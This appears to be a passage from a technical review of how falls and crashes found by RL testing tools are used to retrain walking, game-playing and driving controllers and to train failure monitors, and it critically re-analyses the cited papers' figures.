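Kang and colleagues also tested repairs with other tools. They chose the walker because Mountain Car was too simple and retraining a CARLA driver would have taken over a month. They split the walker's falls into transitions rather than labelling them with better actions. Each transition records a state, the action taken, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended.

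The retraining data combined 10,000 transitions from falls with 90,000 from the walker's original training. Each fall transition had ten times the weight of an original one, so falls made up about 53% of the weighted data. The walker never acted in the simulator during the 50,000 training updates, so it could learn that certain actions had led to a fall but couldn't test whether others worked better.

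Kang and colleagues did this separately with the falls from each of the six methods, then ran all six methods on each retrained walker for 12 hours. The table shows how the number of falls found changed:

| Falls used for retraining | Random testing | MDPFuzz | CureFuzz | G-Model | SeqDivFuzz | Quality diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −24.5% | −0.2% | −7.9% | +15.3% | −51.2% |
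| MDPFuzz | −10.7% | −19.5% | −0.7% | −9.1% | +23.5% | −59.3% |
| CureFuzz | +47.8% | +26.1% | 0.0% | −13.1% | +17.6% | −57.7% |
| G-Model | +27.6% | +15.3% | −2.4% | −14.1% | +17.6% | +2.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −17.5% | −6.7% | −2.0% | −11.9% | −11.8% | −79.5% |
| Quality diversity | +15.1% | +30.7% | −1.5% | −19.5% | +22.4% | −41.5% |

The quality-diversity search produced the best repair, with a 41.5% reduction in falls, when each repair was tested only with the tool that had supplied the falls. But on the same repaired walker, MDPFuzz found 30.7% more falls than before the repair, and random testing found 15.1% more. The last column also shows that the quality-diversity search is a lenient test. It found far fewer falls after almost every repair, and repairs using falls from four other methods reduced its total more than the repair using its own.

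Random testing is the best measure of overall safety here, because it doesn't favour any kind of starting state and still finds thousands of falls. It showed that three repairs made the walker safer and three made it less safe. Kang and colleagues suspect that very unusual crashes, such as those CureFuzz finds, shift the training data too far from ordinary walking.

Only SeqDivFuzz's falls improved the results against every method, by 2.0% to 79.5%. (The paper's text gives 17.5% as the lower end, which doesn't match its table.) Kang and colleagues credit the way the tool discards repetitive episodes. They may be right, but its falls on this task formed only two clusters of behaviour. It found 85 falls before the repair, compared with 8,952 for MDPFuzz. Finding many falls gave a tool little advantage, because 10,000 transitions amount to only about 34 falls of 300 steps.

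The size of these effects is uncertain. Kang and colleagues report no spread for them, and they did not retrain a walker on ordinary transitions alone, which would show how much the falls contributed. Random testing also found only 4,399 falls before the repairs, against 8,026 in the main comparison. Kang and colleagues don't explain this difference, which is larger than most of the changes in the table.

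### Old failures and new ones

Kang and colleagues also ran each retrained walker on the 1,000 random courses they had used to estimate the original failure rate of 1.6%. They report the new failure rate and the share of newly introduced failures. If both are shares of all 1,000 courses, subtracting one from the other gives the number of old failures that remained:

| Falls used for retraining | Failure rate | Old failures remaining, out of 16 | New failures |
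|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.6% | 6 | 20 |
| MDPFuzz | 1.3% | 4 | 9 |
| CureFuzz | 1.7% | 4 | 13 |
| G-Model | 1.3% | 2 | 11 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1.6% | 2 | 14 |
| Quality diversity | 1.9% | 4 | 15 |

Every repair removed at least ten of the 16 original failures but introduced at least nine new ones. The paper's text lists G-Model among the methods whose crashes may make the walker worse overall, but its table shows that the rate fell after repair with G-Model's crashes and rose after repair with those from the quality-diversity search.

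With so few failures, most of these differences in the overall rate could be due to chance. The walker retrained on the falls that random testing found failed more often on the 1,000 courses, but 12 hours of random testing, a longer test and so better evidence, found 8.1% fewer falls.

Retraining may not have caused most of the new failures. If the simulator draws new obstacle sizes for every run, the original walker would also fall on mostly different courses the second time. Running the original walker twice on the same 1,000 courses would show how many failures change without retraining.

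### Learning from successful runs

Kang and colleagues trained the walker on its falls but not on examples of how to avoid them. In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024) used successful runs instead. One of their controllers played the video game *Super Mario Bros.* A search found one way to complete each level, and fuzzing then produced many others. Wherever the controller lost a life in a test, the researchers retrained it on the parts of the successful runs that passed nearby. They gradually raised these examples' share of the training data from zero to half, to avoid a sudden change.

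On level 4, the first round of repair fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, so the controller became less safe overall. A second round fixed most of the new failures, leaving only one test case that still failed, in three of five runs. Tappler and colleagues gave the original controller the same amount of extra ordinary training. This did not make it safer on level 3 and made it less safe on level 4, so extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement. The ACAS Xu and walking experiments did not include this comparison.

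The same method reduced failures on a grid with lava fields to 0.62% of tests. The paper's text gives the original rate as 16%, but its chart only goes up to 3%, so the correct figure is probably 1.6%. In that case, the repair removed about 61% of the failures rather than 96%.

Developers can also use failures while a controller is still training. In *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested controllers 50 times during training on a fixed pool of 500 or 1,000 pairs of starting states. If a controller earned less reward from the easier state in a pair than from the harder one, they used the easier state as a starting point for further training. Up to half of the training episodes began from such states.

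Compared with ordinary training, this clearly reduced the number of faulty starts in two of six environments, including Lunar Lander, and slightly reduced it in two more. Results were mixed in the other two. One was the bipedal walker, where the number fell only for controllers with rewards between 230 and 250. The researchers suggest that a controller can lose its ability to handle ordinary starts while it trains on faulty ones, and then go back and forth without improving. They counted faulty starts from the same pool they used for training, so the count may overstate the benefit.

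### Dangerous traffic as training data

Driving researchers have reported larger gains, usually by training controllers on generated dangerous traffic. *ChatScene* (2024) reports 51% fewer collisions after further training on such scenes. *LLM-attacker* (2025) uses a language model to choose which vehicles should endanger the tested car. Training on 385 recorded traffic scenes and dangerous versions of them roughly halved collisions compared with training on the recordings alone. In tests based on 100 other recordings, collisions fell in both the unaltered and the dangerous scenes. The result for unaltered scenes is more convincing because those scenes did not come from the attack generator.

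Repairs can also work better when the scenes target the controller being repaired. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) used targeted scenes to reduce the collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for one driving system and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another. Dangerous scenes that did not target either system lowered the first system's rate to 19.1% but not the second's, which was 38.8%. A shared library of crashes might therefore repair some controllers but not others.

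### How much warning a monitor gives

Researchers can also use crashes to train a monitor, a separate program that watches the controller and raises an alarm so that a person or a backup system can take over. Pang and colleagues built one that tracks which units are active in the controller's neural network. It clusters the activity patterns from normal runs and from crashes, and raises an alarm when a new pattern is too far from the normal ones.

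The detector's AUC was above 0.78 for all five controllers. AUC is the chance that a random crash pattern gets a higher alarm score than a random normal one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers used 6,000 patterns, half of them from crashes, and randomly set aside 20% for testing. If patterns from one episode ended up in both the training and test sets, the test was too easy, because two frames a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. The paper doesn't report how long before a crash the alarm would sound.

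The 2026 monitor by Kang and colleagues uses 25 steps of the walker's observations and actions to predict whether the episode will end in a fall. It needs no access to the network's internals. The team trained a separate monitor on the falls from each of the six methods and tested each monitor on the falls from all six. Accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 100% and was at least 95% in 29 of the 36 combinations. The false alarm rate was mostly below 1% and never above 5.2%.

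Accuracy overstates how well the monitors work, because only 30% of the samples came from falls, and a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 70% accurate. The monitor trained on falls found by random testing was 93.2% accurate when tested with the falls CureFuzz found. Its false-alarm rate was 0.24%, so nearly all of its errors were missed falls, and it must have missed about 22% of the falls.

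Some of the data may also have appeared in both training and testing. Each set of 3,000 samples needs 900 falls, but SeqDivFuzz found fewer than 100 per campaign, or about 485 across the five runs of the main comparison. Unless the researchers ran further campaigns, they must have used some of those falls more than once.

The main problem is that, for episodes that ended in a fall, the monitor's input was the last 25 steps before it. BipedalWalker runs at 50 steps per second, so this is the final half second, when the robot may already be toppling. The samples from successful runs came from random moments, so the monitor mostly had to distinguish a falling robot from a walking one. The test therefore shows that the monitor can recognise a fall in progress, but not that it can warn of one beforehand.

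To measure the warning time, a tester could end the 25-step window earlier, for example 10, 25 or 50 steps before the fall, and see how quickly accuracy drops. The reference controller could then take over at each alarm to test whether the alarm came early enough for it to prevent the fall.

False alarms also add up during a run. A 300-step walk contains 12 separate windows of 25 steps. If errors in different windows were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.24% per window would trigger an alarm in nearly 3% of safe walks. Only 1.6% of walks end in a fall, so most alarms would be false even if the monitor caught every fall.

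Earlier warnings are possible on some tasks. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) estimates the probability of a safety violation at every step, and on three common test problems it could predict violations about halfway through the episode. It uses the controller's Q-values, which estimate the future reward for each possible action. The method divides each Q-value by a chosen number, d, rounds up, and groups states whose results all match. With d = 10, for example, values of 42 and 47 both become 5, while 38 becomes 4. This leaves far fewer distinct states for the monitor to learn about.

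The method requires a fixed list of actions, so it doesn't directly fit the walker, whose motor speeds vary continuously. ACAS Xu would fit better, since its networks already score five advisories. ACAS Xu needs much earlier warnings than the walker does, because a slow drone can take about 14 seconds to turn clear of an intruder.
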